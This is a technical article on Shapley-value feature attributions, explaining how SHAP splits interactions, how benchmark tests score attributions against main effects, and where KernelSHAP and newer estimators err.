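At (1, 1, 1), the attribution of x1 is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and the attributions of x2 and x3 are also zero. All three remain zero if only one input changes to −1. The trace at (1, 1, 1) is therefore identical to that of a function that always returns 0, although the function being explained returns 4 when exactly two inputs are −1 and −12 when all three are.

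The proof of this direction assumes that the class is at least as rich as the class of all additive functions. Without that assumption, the result can fail. A class that contains only x1·x2 and −x1·x2 consists entirely of interactions, but a single attribution tells them apart. Even with the assumption, there are exceptions when the inputs take very few values. For two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the trace determines both main effects and the interaction. In the test function, the attribution of x2 changes from 1 to −1 when x1 changes and x2 stays at 1. With independent inputs, only an interaction can cause this, and the size of the change gives its coefficient.

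The theorem also sets a demanding task, identifying a function completely from attributions at one point and at points that differ from it in one feature. The theorem doesn't contradict the averaging result, which uses attributions from the whole input distribution. It applies most directly to someone like the doctor explaining one patient's prediction, who may be able to vary one feature at a time but has no overview of the function.

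Enouen and Liu derive a practical check from the theorem, which is whether an additive model trained on the same data is as accurate as the original model. If it is, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. On bicycle rental data, an additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.59% for a neural network. Adding a few interactions to the additive model lowered this to 6.23%, which indicates that interactions accounted for the gap.

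Because the function is known, this check doesn't require training a model. If the inputs are independent, the best additive approximation is the constant plus the main effects. This approximation explains 20% of the variance of the two-feature test function and 92.5% of the variance of Friedman's function. But a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that individual attributions are close to main effects. In Friedman's function at x1 = x2 = 1, the main effect of x1 is 1.12 and the interaction of x1 and x2 is −7.49. The attribution of x1 includes half of that interaction, which brings it to −2.62, the opposite sign from the main effect.

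### What the axioms ask for

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that splitting interactions equally is not a malfunction, because the axioms require it. Suppose that a function has five features and that, at some input, the only nonzero dividend is 4, for x1 and x2 together. The dummy axiom gives the other three features zero. Symmetry gives x1 and x2 equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts add up to 4, so each gets 2. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of functions with one nonzero dividend each, so additivity settles every other case.

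Reporting only the main effects would violate efficiency. In the test function at (1, 1), the main effects add up to 1, but the output is 3 above its average, so the attributions must also include the remaining 2. Assigning all of it to x1 because x1 appears in both terms of the formula would violate symmetry, since the interaction by itself is symmetric in the two features. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) similarly presents the Shapley rule for variances as an answer to how features should share an interaction if their importance measures must sum to one.

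The reply is right about the method, because the Shapley axioms don't require separating main effects from interactions. No method could separate them in general with one number per feature, because at a single point a function of 20 features has 20 attributions but 1,048,575 components besides the constant. Bordt and von Luxburg, who proved that Shapley values recover additive models, explicitly do not claim that the values are a suitable explanation for every function.

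Even so, a SHAP value is commonly misread as the feature's effect. In the test function, the attribution of 1 for x2 at (1, 1) is an equal share of the interaction, not a main effect. Separating main effects from interactions requires either attributions from many points or additional numbers for groups of features, such as Shapley interaction values.

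## Deciding what counts as a match

At the point (1, 1) of the two-feature test function, the exact Shapley attributions are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. Whether a test counts these numbers as correct depends on what it compares them with. There are four obvious candidates:

| Target at (1, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| main effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| main effect plus all interactions of the feature | 3 | 2 | 5 |
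| exact Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| joint value of the interacting group | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The second row gives the output minus its expected value when only that feature is unknown. The variance of this difference is the total index, which *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) defines as the expected variance that remains once every other feature is fixed. The last row credits each member of an interacting group with everything the group contributes. Only the Shapley values add up to the right total, as efficiency requires, and they differ from the other three targets for both features.

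The target can reverse a ranking. Hiabu and colleagues compared SHAP importance with separate main-effect and interaction importance for the function x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4, using a boosted tree model. If the inputs are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, one can work out the exact averages by hand:

| Average absolute value | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
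| exact Shapley value | 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| main effect plus all interactions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first feature ties for first place by main effects, comes second by Shapley values and comes last when all interactions count in full.

### Three sources of the gap

If the target is the main effect of the generating function and the inputs are independent, the gap between a computed attribution and the target is the sum of three differences. Suppose that fitting a model to data from the test function gives 0.9·x1 + 1.6·x1·x2, and that KernelSHAP returns 1.75 for x1, again at the point (1, 1).

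| Quantity for x1 | Value | Minus the next row |
|---|---|---|
| computed attribution | 1.75 | 0.05: estimation error |
| exact attribution of the fitted model | 1.70 | −0.30: error of the fitted model |
| exact attribution of the generating function | 2.00 | 1.00: interaction part |
| main effect of the generating function | 1.00 | |

The total gap is 0.75. It would be 1.00 with a perfect model and an exact computation, so the model's error makes the attribution look more like a main effect. If the model had learned only x1, its attribution would equal the main effect exactly, even though the model would miss 80% of the function's variance. A small total gap is therefore weak evidence that a method recovers main effects.

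Estimation error is the method's output minus the exact Shapley values of the same function, computed with the same background sample. Exact values are easy to compute for a few features, since seven features have only 128 coalitions. With many features, one can use a function whose exact values follow from its formula. Repeating the estimation with new random seeds shows how much the estimates vary but not whether they are biased. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) traces bias and variance to how a method removes features and how it estimates the resulting values. It recommends that any analysis report both choices and the baseline distribution.

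If the method queries the generating function directly, there is no error from model fitting. Otherwise, one can measure that error by comparing the fitted model's exact attributions with those of the generating function, preferably over several fits, because a single fit may be unusually good or bad. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) give a design for this in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, using partial dependence and a related kind of effect curve. They train a model on each of many datasets and compute one curve per model. The average curve minus the true function's curve gives the bias, and the spread of the curves gives the total variance. Recomputing each model's curve on fresh samples shows how much of that variance comes from estimation, and the rest comes from differences between the models.

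The same design works for attributions if the exact attribution of the generating function replaces the true curve. The error Heiß and colleagues measure has no interaction part because they compare each estimate with a true quantity of the same kind. For attributions, the function's components determine the interaction part, so finding it requires no experiment.

### Matching groups of features

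In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ran the largest early test of this kind. They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. Some formulas had no interactions, and others had interactions between two or three features. Up to 95% of the features had no effect on the output. All inputs were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The explanation methods queried the formulas directly, so no fitted model could introduce errors.

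A formula's written terms don't correspond one-to-one to attributions, because a term such as 2·x1·x2 involves two features and an attribution only one. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MatchEffects, deals with this by comparing totals. For the function x1 + 2·x1·x2 + x3, it works as follows:

1. List the features in each written term, which gives {1}, {1, 2} and {3}, and the feature in each attribution, which gives {1}, {2} and {3}.
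2. Link each term to every attribution with which it shares a feature.
3. Put everything that is linked, directly or through other links, into one group. The first two terms form a group with the attributions of x1 and x2. The term x3 forms a group with its own attribution.
4. Add up the terms in each group, and separately add up the attributions. If the two sides of a group contain exactly the same sets of features, compare them one by one instead.
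5. SHAP values measure departures from an average, so add the average of the group's terms to the SHAP total.
6. Treat the group totals as two lists of numbers and compute the distance between them.

The test used two distances. Euclidean distance measures how far apart the totals are. Cosine distance measures whether the totals have the right proportions and signs. Cosine distance runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*).

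KernelSHAP came closest to the true totals on both distances. The other four methods were partial dependence; LIME and MAPLE, which fit linear models around the point of interest; and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates the observational value function. Every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the order of those interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer answered the question in their title with "a nuanced 'no.'"

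Each method's average covers a different set of formulas. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, but LIME did so for only 39% and SHAPR for 40%. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew because, among the large formulas, it had produced explanations only for the simpler ones. Whether LIME or MAPLE ranked higher also depended on the distance used.

### Why exact Shapley values should pass

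MatchEffects can't detect how a method divides an interaction among its features. In the example above, at (1, 1, 1), the terms of the first group add up to 3, and so do the attributions of x1 and x2, which are 2 and 1. Attributions of 3 and 0, or 10 and −7, would also pass.

Exact interventional Shapley values pass for every formula. No two groups share a feature, so the function is a sum of one function per group. The additivity and dummy axioms imply that a feature's attribution depends only on the function of its own group. Efficiency implies that the attributions in a group add up to that function's output minus its average, and step 5 adds the average back. This argument holds for interactions of any order and for correlated features.

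Exact main effects, by contrast, fail the test when the function has interactions, because their total leaves the interactions out. A method that recovered every main effect perfectly would then score worse than SHAP.

The reported SHAP errors should therefore come from estimation, not from the way Shapley values split interactions. Most of the paper's details fit this. Carmichael and Scheirer ran KernelSHAP with untuned settings and reduced the background data to 100 rows with k-means clustering. With hundreds of features, KernelSHAP can try only a tiny fraction of the coalitions, and its errors can shift credit from one group to another. On three real tabular datasets, whose models had fewer features but still contained interactions, SHAP's average cosine distance was at most 0.003. It rose to 0.049 for a network that classified 120-pixel images. SHAPR's larger errors on the synthetic formulas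 must also come from estimation, because the two value functions agree when inputs are independent.

The clustering may have added a separate error. The paper takes the averages for step 5 from "the same data" given to SHAP, which could mean all the rows or only the 100 cluster centers. With 1,024 features there were 16,000 rows, so each center was the average of about 160 rows and lay close to zero in every feature. The average of a term such as x1² is 1/3 over the rows but nearly zero over these centers. If KernelSHAP used the centers and step 5 used the rows, the total would be off by almost 1/3 at every point, even with exact Shapley values. This error would also grow with the number of features.

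One example in the appendix fits neither explanation. For x1 + exp(x4) + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1, all the terms fall into a single group, so the test compares only the sum of the attributions of x1 and x4 with the whole output. KernelSHAP forces its attributions to add up to the output minus the background average, however few coalitions it samples. Yet the paper reports an average Euclidean distance of 2.54, and the deviation grows rapidly as one of the features approaches zero. A wrong background average wouldn't explain that growth, because it would shift the total by the same amount everywhere. The cause is more likely a numerical or programming problem than a property of Shapley values.

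Carmichael and Scheirer knew that large groups make matching too easy, so their framework includes a second score for how closely the two sides of each group correspond. Each link's score is the number of features its two sets share, divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. In the two-feature test function, the three links score 1, 1/2 and 1/2, an average of 2/3. A product of three features scores 1/3. A low score means that a match is weak evidence about individual features, but the score doesn't depend on the attributions' values, so it can't show whether any of them is right.

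### Crediting each feature with the whole group

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) also uses groups but reaches the opposite conclusion about Shapley values. Its method finds sets of interacting features and gives each set one joint attribution. In the paper's test, each feature's true value is the joint value of its set. For the function 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1), with inputs that average zero, each feature has a true value of 2 but a Shapley value of 1, which MatchEffects would score as perfect.

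The experiment used three functions of seven independent features and 100 random points per function. Sivill and Flach computed the Shapley values exactly, so none of the error came from sampling coalitions. The average errors of the Shapley values were 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540, while Shapley Sets had an error of zero on all three functions.

These results follow largely from the definition of the true values. If a set of k features has a joint value of g, its Shapley values add up to g, but the supposed true values add up to k·g, so the absolute errors add up to at least (k − 1)·|g| for any function. Shapley Sets reports the joint value itself, so its score of zero shows only that it found the right sets.

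Sivill and Flach argue for this target using the function x1 + 2·x2·x3, with inputs that average zero. At the point (1, 1, 1), all three Shapley values are 1. Sivill and Flach object that changing x2 or x3 has twice the impact of changing x1, and their method gives 1 to x1 and 2 to the pair. But the joint value equals the effect of replacing x2 or x3 alone by its average in this example because neither has a main effect. In the two-feature test function at (1, 1), the joint value is 3, while replacing x2 by its average lowers the output by only 2. A joint value also doesn't show what each feature contributes. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that the function x1·x2·x3 gets a single attribution for all three features.

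### Linear models and the choice of zero

These disagreements may arise even for additive models, which have no interactions to divide. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) tested logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 tabular datasets. The log odds of both models are sums with one term per feature, and the researchers took these terms as the truth. For logistic regression, each term is a coefficient times the feature's value. They ranked the features by the absolute size of the terms and again by the absolute size of the attributions, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

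KernelSHAP scored poorly, with average correlations of 0.396 for logistic regression and 0.401 for naive Bayes. LIME scored 0.497 and 0.552. A simpler method that shuffles one feature at a time did best, with 0.550 and 0.629. For logistic regression, KernelSHAP's correlations ranged from 0.898 on one dataset to −0.301 on another.

Some of the mismatch may arise because the terms used as true scores have not been centered, whereas the exact Shapley values of a linear function are. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues give an example with two binary features whose coefficients are both 0.422. At (1, 0), their true scores are 0.422 and 0. If each feature averages 0.5, the exact Shapley values are 0.211 and −0.211. The features then tie when ranked by absolute size, so the exact values can't reproduce the supposedly correct ranking, which puts the first feature ahead of the second.

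Carmichael and Scheirer similarly object to earlier tests that used bare coefficients as the truth. A SHAP value is a contribution to the output, so the coefficient must be multiplied by the feature's value and then adjusted for the average. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues multiply but don't adjust, and argue that theirs is the only decomposition the model itself uses. But measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius changes this product even when the model's predictions, and therefore the Shapley values, stay the same.

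Their results depended heavily on scaling. For logistic regression, SHAP's average correlation was 0.396 when each numerical feature had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but 0.618 with a scaling method less sensitive to outliers. SHAP went from the worst of the three methods to the best, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. Centering can't be the whole explanation, because features with a mean of zero should have favored SHAP, but it does mean that the low correlations are not good evidence that SHAP misdescribes linear models.

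### What different scores hide

Even with a fixed target, the result depends on how one scores the match. The table uses the function from Hiabu and colleagues again, with independent ±1 inputs and an added fifth feature that has no effect. It compares the exact Shapley values with the main effects at two points. A feature is "found" if its attribution is nonzero.

| Score | x1 to x4 = 1, 1, 1, 1 | x1 to x4 = 1, −1, 1, −1 |
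|---|---|---|
| average absolute error | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| rank correlation of absolute values | 0.87 | 0 |
| precision among the top two | 100% | 50% |
| features with an effect on the output that were found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The average error at the first point looks small, but most of it comes from x4, which has an attribution of −0.67 and no main effect. Reporting the error for each component would show this. But these errors depend on the scale of the output, so a few functions with very large values can dominate an average over many functions. Carmichael and Scheirer avoid this for individual effects by dividing the typical error by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the true values. One should also take absolute values or squares before averaging, so that errors of opposite sign don't cancel.

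Cosine distance doesn't depend on scale, but this means that attributions that are all twice as large as they should be get a perfect score. Attributions in the wrong order can also score well. In an example from Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, the true scores are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42, and the attributions are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12. The ranking is reversed, yet the cosine similarity is 0.81, where 1 is perfect. If MatchEffects puts all features into one group, each list contains a single number, and cosine distance shows only whether the two signs agree.

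Rank correlation detects the reversed order but ignores the size of the errors. When it uses absolute values, as in the linear-model test, it also ignores signs, so an attribution of −1 matches a main effect of 1. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues point out that many unimportant features can lower the score, because their order is more or less random.

Precision among the top k features avoids that problem by counting how many of the k features with the largest attributions are also among the k with the largest true effects. The score is unaffected by how the method ordered those features or what it assigned to the others. At the first point in the table, x1 and x3 take the top two places, and the −0.67 for x4 does not change the score. The score also depends on k. Choosing two features out of five at random gives a precision of 40% on average, so a method needs to do considerably better than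 that.

Recovering the active features, those that affect the output at all, is the easiest of these tests for Shapley values. Because of the dummy axiom, any false discovery comes from estimation or from a fitted model. Estimates are rarely exactly zero, so in practice one needs a threshold. Carmichael and Scheirer set an effect to zero if all its estimated contributions are within a small tolerance. But a score for recovering active features does not distinguish main effects from interactions. In the two-feature test function, it counts the attribution of x2 as a success at every point, although x2 has no main effect.

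## Estimating the values by querying the function: KernelSHAP

When KernelSHAP queries the known function directly, its results can differ from the exact Shapley values only because of estimation error. This error can assign nonzero values to features that the function never uses.

### The algorithm

To explain the output at a point x with d features, KernelSHAP takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of coalitions, leaving out the empty one and the one with all features.
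2. For each chosen coalition S, copy the background sample and overwrite the columns of the features in S with their values at x.
3. Run the function on the altered rows and average the outputs. The average is v(S).
4. Give each coalition the weight w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
5. Find the attributions that minimize the sum of w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]² over the chosen coalitions, where the inner sum covers the features in S. All d attributions together must add up to f(x) − v(∅).

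Step 5 fits v(S) as if each known feature added a fixed amount to the average output. When features interact, no fixed amounts fit every coalition, and the weights decide which coalitions the fit favors. With six features they are as follows:

| Features in the coalition | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 1/24 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 20 | 1/36 | 0.556 |
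| 4 | 15 | 1/24 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The first and last rows contain 12 of the 62 coalitions and carry 53% of the weight. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which amounts to an infinite weight. The regression therefore has to match their values exactly, and the constraint in step 5 ensures that it does.

The two-feature test function shows how the constraint works. At (1, 1), the expected output is 0 with nothing known, 1 with x1 known, 0 with x2 known and 3 with both known. Without the constraint, the best fit would be 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, which are the main effects. The constraint requires the attributions to sum to 3. Since the two single-feature coalitions have the same weight, the regression splits the remaining 2 equally between the attributions, giving the exact Shapley values of 2 and 1.

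### Why all coalitions give the exact values

Herren and colleagues prove that the regression returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. Every feature belongs to equally many coalitions of each size, so the regression equations are symmetric and have a short solution. Each attribution φᵢ is a weighted sum of the expected outputs, in which v(S) has the multiplier

- (|S| − 1)! (d − |S|)! / d! if S contains feature i
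- −|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! if it does not

The Shapley formula has the same multipliers. It adds v(S) when S is the coalition just after feature i joins and subtracts v(S) when S is the coalition just before it joins.

The proof assumes the regression uses every coalition. With only some of them, the regression returns a different weighted sum, which may not be close to the Shapley value.

### What 2d coalitions can recover

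According to Herren and colleagues, the shap package starts with the coalitions of one feature and their complements, which contain all features but one. If the budget allows, it goes on to coalitions of two features and their complements, and so on. Once the remaining budget is too small to cover every coalition of a given size, the package uses it on randomly chosen coalitions.

Herren and colleagues show for six features that the first 12 coalitions already allocate main effects and two-way interactions correctly. In general this takes 2d coalitions, or 2d queries per background row. A short calculation shows why. Let aᵢ be the change in expected output when feature i becomes known first, and bᵢ the change when it becomes known last. All 2d coalitions have the same weight. Because the attributions must have the right total, fitting the coalition that lacks only feature i is the same as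 fitting φᵢ to bᵢ. The regression therefore looks for attributions close to both aᵢ and bᵢ, and its solution is

φᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ) / 2 + c

where c is the same for every feature and corrects the total.

A main effect counts fully in both aᵢ and bᵢ, so their average contains all of it. A two-way interaction involving feature i adds nothing when i comes first and its whole value when i comes last, so the average contains half of it. If there are no higher-order interactions, the total is already right and c is zero.

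Neither Friedman's function nor the Ishigami function has interactions above two-way. With ten inputs, Friedman's function has 1,024 coalitions, but 20 of them are enough for exact attributions relative to a given background sample. These two benchmarks therefore can't reveal errors from leaving out coalitions.

### Where the shortcut fails

A three-way interaction also adds nothing when one of its features comes first and its whole value when that feature comes last. Averaging these two cases gives each of the three features half of the interaction instead of a third.

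Take the function 12·x1·x2·x3 with six independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, at the point where all six equal 1. The expected output is 12 if the first three features are known and 0 otherwise. The averages of aᵢ and bᵢ are 6, 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 18. The total should be 12, so the regression subtracts 1 from every feature, including the three that the function doesn't use. The results are 5, 5, 5, −1, −1 and −1, where the exact values are 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0. Adding the remaining coalitions gradually removes the error:

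| Sizes of coalitions included | Number of coalitions | Attribution of x1, x2 and x3 | Attribution of x4, x5 and x6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 12 | 5 each | −1 each |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 42 | 4.25 each | −0.25 each |
| all | 62 | 4 each | 0 each |

The attributions in every row add up to 12, so checking the total doesn't reveal the problem. Adding more unused features reduces the false credit each one gets but doesn't eliminate it. With 50 features and 100 coalitions, the three active features get 5.88 each and the other 47 get −0.12 each, or −5.64 together.

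### Why complements help

Random coalitions can replace the 2d fixed ones if each is paired with its complement. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that when no interaction involves more than two features, any d − 1 coalitions and their complements give exact Shapley values if the regression has a unique solution.

To see why, suppose the average output is zero. Under the constraint, a coalition S and its complement Sᶜ affect the fit only through ½[v(S) + f(x) − v(Sᶜ)]. For a two-way interaction worth m, this quantity is m if S contains both features, m/2 if it contains one and 0 if it contains neither. Assigning m/2 to each feature reproduces these values exactly. For a three-way interaction worth m, the quantity is m if S contains all three features, m/2 if it contains one or two and 0 if it contains none. No fixed amounts per feature can reproduce those values.

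Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extend the result to functions with interactions of any order. They prove that KernelSHAP with complementary pairs returns the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features, provided there are enough coalitions to fit the larger one. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, trace the benefit of pairing to the Shapley value itself, which depends only on the differences between coalitions and their complements. The multipliers above confirm this. If S contains feature i, the multiplier of v(S) is exactly the negative of the multiplier of v(Sᶜ), so

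φᵢ = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (d − |S|)! / d! ] · [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ]

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i.

PermutationSHAP, an alternative, makes different errors. It reveals the features in a random order and then in reverse, and averages the changes in expected output for each feature. For 12·x1·x2·x3, revealing features 1 to 6 in order and then in reverse gives attributions of 6, 0, 6, 0, 0 and 0. The split among the active features is worse than KernelSHAP's, but the unused features correctly get zero.

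Mayer and Wüthrich prove that PermutationSHAP always gives the correct total attribution to each group of features that doesn't interact with the others, and that KernelSHAP can give a wrong total. In one of their examples, the first two of five features interact only with each other, and the first feature's exact attribution is −0.8153. PermutationSHAP gives this value from one feature order and its reverse, while KernelSHAP gives −0.8593 from 100 random coalitions and their complements.

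### Error from the background sample

Sampling more coalitions brings the estimates closer to the exact Shapley values for the chosen background sample, but those values can still differ from the exact values for the true input distribution.

Herren and colleagues show that the attributions for a background sample are the average of the attributions computed with each row as the only background. For the test function at (1, 1), the four possible rows give very different results:

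| Background row (x1, x2) | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 4 |
| −1, 1 | 6 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| average | 2 | 1 |

The standard deviations of the two columns are 2.45 and 1.73. With 100 random background rows, the typical errors are therefore 0.24 for x1 and 0.17 for x2. Querying more coalitions can't reduce these errors, because two features have only four coalitions and the calculation already uses all four.

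Background error affects even additive functions. For the term 10·x4 in Friedman's function, using 100 random background rows shifts the attribution of x4 up or down by about 0.29, and the shift is the same at every point. A feature the function does not use has an attribution of exactly zero for every background sample, so if KernelSHAP gives it any other value, the cause must be missing coalitions or a numerical error.

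One can also draw a single random row for each sampled coalition. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, developed this approach for measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset, including Shapley effects. In their experiments, methods that averaged over the data for each coalition were too slow to converge. The approach also works for a single prediction, but the random rows add noise to each v(S), so 2d coalitions no longer give exact values for functions with only two-way interactions.

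### Using a single baseline

Some users replace the background sample with one baseline row, such as the average of the data or all zeros. This reduces the queries to one per coalition but changes what KernelSHAP estimates. In the table above, the attribution of x2 is 4 with one baseline and 0 with the other three. Sarpong and Commey list the single baseline as a separate value function, the limiting case of the interventional one.

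Each dividend is still split equally among its features, but the dividends now describe departures from the baseline. The dividend for x1 alone is the change in output when x1 moves from its baseline value and every other feature stays at baseline. These dividends are zero at the baseline and need not average to zero over the data, so they generally differ from main effects and interactions. Comparing single-baseline attributions with functional ANOVA components will therefore show mismatches even if the attributions are computed exactly.

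However, a baseline at the average of each input gives the same attributions as the full distribution if the inputs are independent and every term is a product of different features. For the test function, a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 2 and 1 at (1, 1), although neither input ever equals 0.

Curved terms break this agreement. For example, one of Herren and colleagues' functions contains 0.125·x3². At x3 = 1, the attribution to x3 is 0.125 with a baseline of zero but 0 with a standard normal background, because x3² averages 1 over that background. Herren and colleagues cite advice from Google to use a single baseline only when there is an informative reference value.

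### How quickly the estimates converge

Covert and Lee studied the error from sampling coalitions. They derived a version of KernelSHAP that is provably unbiased, meaning its estimates average to the exact values over repeated runs. They counted how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy when explaining 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table shows these counts relative to the version that needed the fewest.

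| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| unbiased, with complements | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| original, with complements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sampling each subset together with its complement made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. The version without bias was far slower. When Covert and Lee ran the original method 250 times on a census prediction, almost all of its error was random variation between runs and very little was bias.

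They proved that the unbiased version's typical error halves when the number of sampled coalitions quadruples. They observed the same rate for the original method, and Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it. In an example with four features and 1,000 repetitions, Mayer and Wüthrich's formula predicted the error accurately with as few as 256 samples.

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error of any attribution falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Because the error shrinks at this rate, they can also estimate how many coalitions they will need. If the largest standard error is 5% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% should take about 25,000 in total.

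### Newer estimators

More recent methods get closer to the exact values with the same number of coalitions. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which draws a coalition's size uniformly from 1 to d − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. Sampling in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights favors very small and very large coalitions. With 50 features, 23% of the draws have size 1 or 49, compared with 4% under Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP is guaranteed to get close to the best possible fit in the regression with a number of coalitions that grows only slightly faster than d. This guarantee covers only the fit, so it doesn't directly limit the error of each attribution.

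*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) introduces Regression MSR. This method fits a simpler function to the queried coalitions, computes that function's exact Shapley values and adds an estimate of what the fit missed. With boosted trees as the simpler function, its average error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

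PolySHAP adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. Complementary pairs already account for two-way interactions, so PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only once it includes three-way terms. With 20 features, there are 1,140 possible three-way interactions, and the regression needs at least as many coalitions as terms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which uses trees to find the important terms and leaves out those that can't affect the Shapley values.

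Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared 11 estimators using about 100 coalitions per feature. The table shows the average squared errors for five of them on four of the eight test cases. CG60 is synthetic.

| Estimator | Estate (15 features) | Cancer (30) | CG60 (60) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random orders | 0.0053 | 0.00011 | 0.00014 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00034 | 0.000032 | 0.000025 | 0.75 |
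| PolySHAP, three-way terms | 0.00000032 | 0.000040 | not run | not run |
| Regression MSR | 0.000013 | 0.00030 | 0.000076 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.00000051 | 0.0000042 | 0.0000062 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight cases, though PolySHAP was slightly better on the 15-feature case. Regression MSR did worse than Leverage SHAP on Cancer and CG60. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco point out that tree-based estimators have an advantage on the tabular cases because the models being explained are also tree-based. A tester whose function is a smooth formula shouldn't expect the same gains.

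### Running the test

The following procedure keeps estimation error well below the mismatch under study.

1. **Fix the background sample.** If the inputs take only a few equally likely combinations, use one row for each. Otherwise, compute attributions for single rows and use their standard deviation to choose the sample size. In the test function at (1, 1), the attribution of x1 differs from its main effect by 1. Reducing the background error to a tenth of that takes about 600 random rows.
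2. **Use every coalition when there are few features.** Twelve features have 4,096 coalitions, so 100 background rows require about 410,000 runs of the function, which is fast for most formulas. No error from sampling coalitions then remains.
3. **With more features, increase the budget in stages.** Include complements and quadruple the number of coalitions at each stage. Run each stage with several random seeds. Stop when both the change from the previous stage and the spread between seeds are below a tenth of the mismatch.
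4. **Turn off any penalty on the regression.** Covert and Lee note that the shap package can add one that pushes coefficients toward zero. This may hide false credit to unused features, and it may also erase small attributions that are real.
5. **Add unused features and at least one three-way interaction.** The attributions of the unused features then measure the error from missing coalitions directly.

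KernelSHAP estimates can agree across seeds and still be wrong. With six features and a budget of 12 coalitions, the shap package's sampling scheme picks the same 12 coalitions every time. Every run on 12·x1·x2·x3 therefore returns 5, 5, 5, −1, −1 and −1, and only a larger budget reveals the error.

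## Correlated inputs and the choice of value function

With independent inputs, three definitions of the main effect of x1 give the same curve. The first is how far the expected output moves from its average when x1 is set to a value and the other inputs vary as usual. The second is the average output over the cases with that value of x1. The third is the x1 term in the best additive approximation to the function. With correlated inputs the three curves usually differ, so a tester has to choose one before checking whether attributions match it.

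If x1 and x2 are both normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the average output of the function x1·x2 is 0.5.

| Definition | Part that depends on x1 alone |
|---|---|
| set x1 and let x2 vary as usual | −0.5 |
| average over the cases with that x1 | 0.5·(x1² − 1) |
| best additive approximation | 0.4·(x1² − 1) |

Setting x1 leaves the average of x2 at zero, so the expected output is 0 at every value of x1. But among cases where x1 = 2, x2 averages 1 and the output averages 2, which is 1.5 above the overall average. The third definition gives a smaller coefficient because x1² and x2² are correlated, and the additive approximation must count their overlap only once.

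Each definition extends to interactions to give a full decomposition. The first gives the dividends of the interventional value function, which Hiabu and colleagues connected to partial dependence. The second gives those of the observational value function. The third gives the generalized functional ANOVA, which Giles Hooker formulated in 2007 as a constrained least-squares problem. This decomposition requires each component to be orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of its inputs, so the interaction of x1 and x2 contains nothing that a function of x1 alone or x2 alone could express. Ferrere and colleagues point out that components whose input sets are not nested, such as two main effects, may still be correlated, so the component variances no longer sum to the function's total variance.

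Conversely, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every decomposition comes from exactly one value function, in which v(S) is the sum of the components that involve only features in S. The generalized functional ANOVA therefore has its own Shapley values, and choosing a value function amounts to choosing a definition of the main effect.

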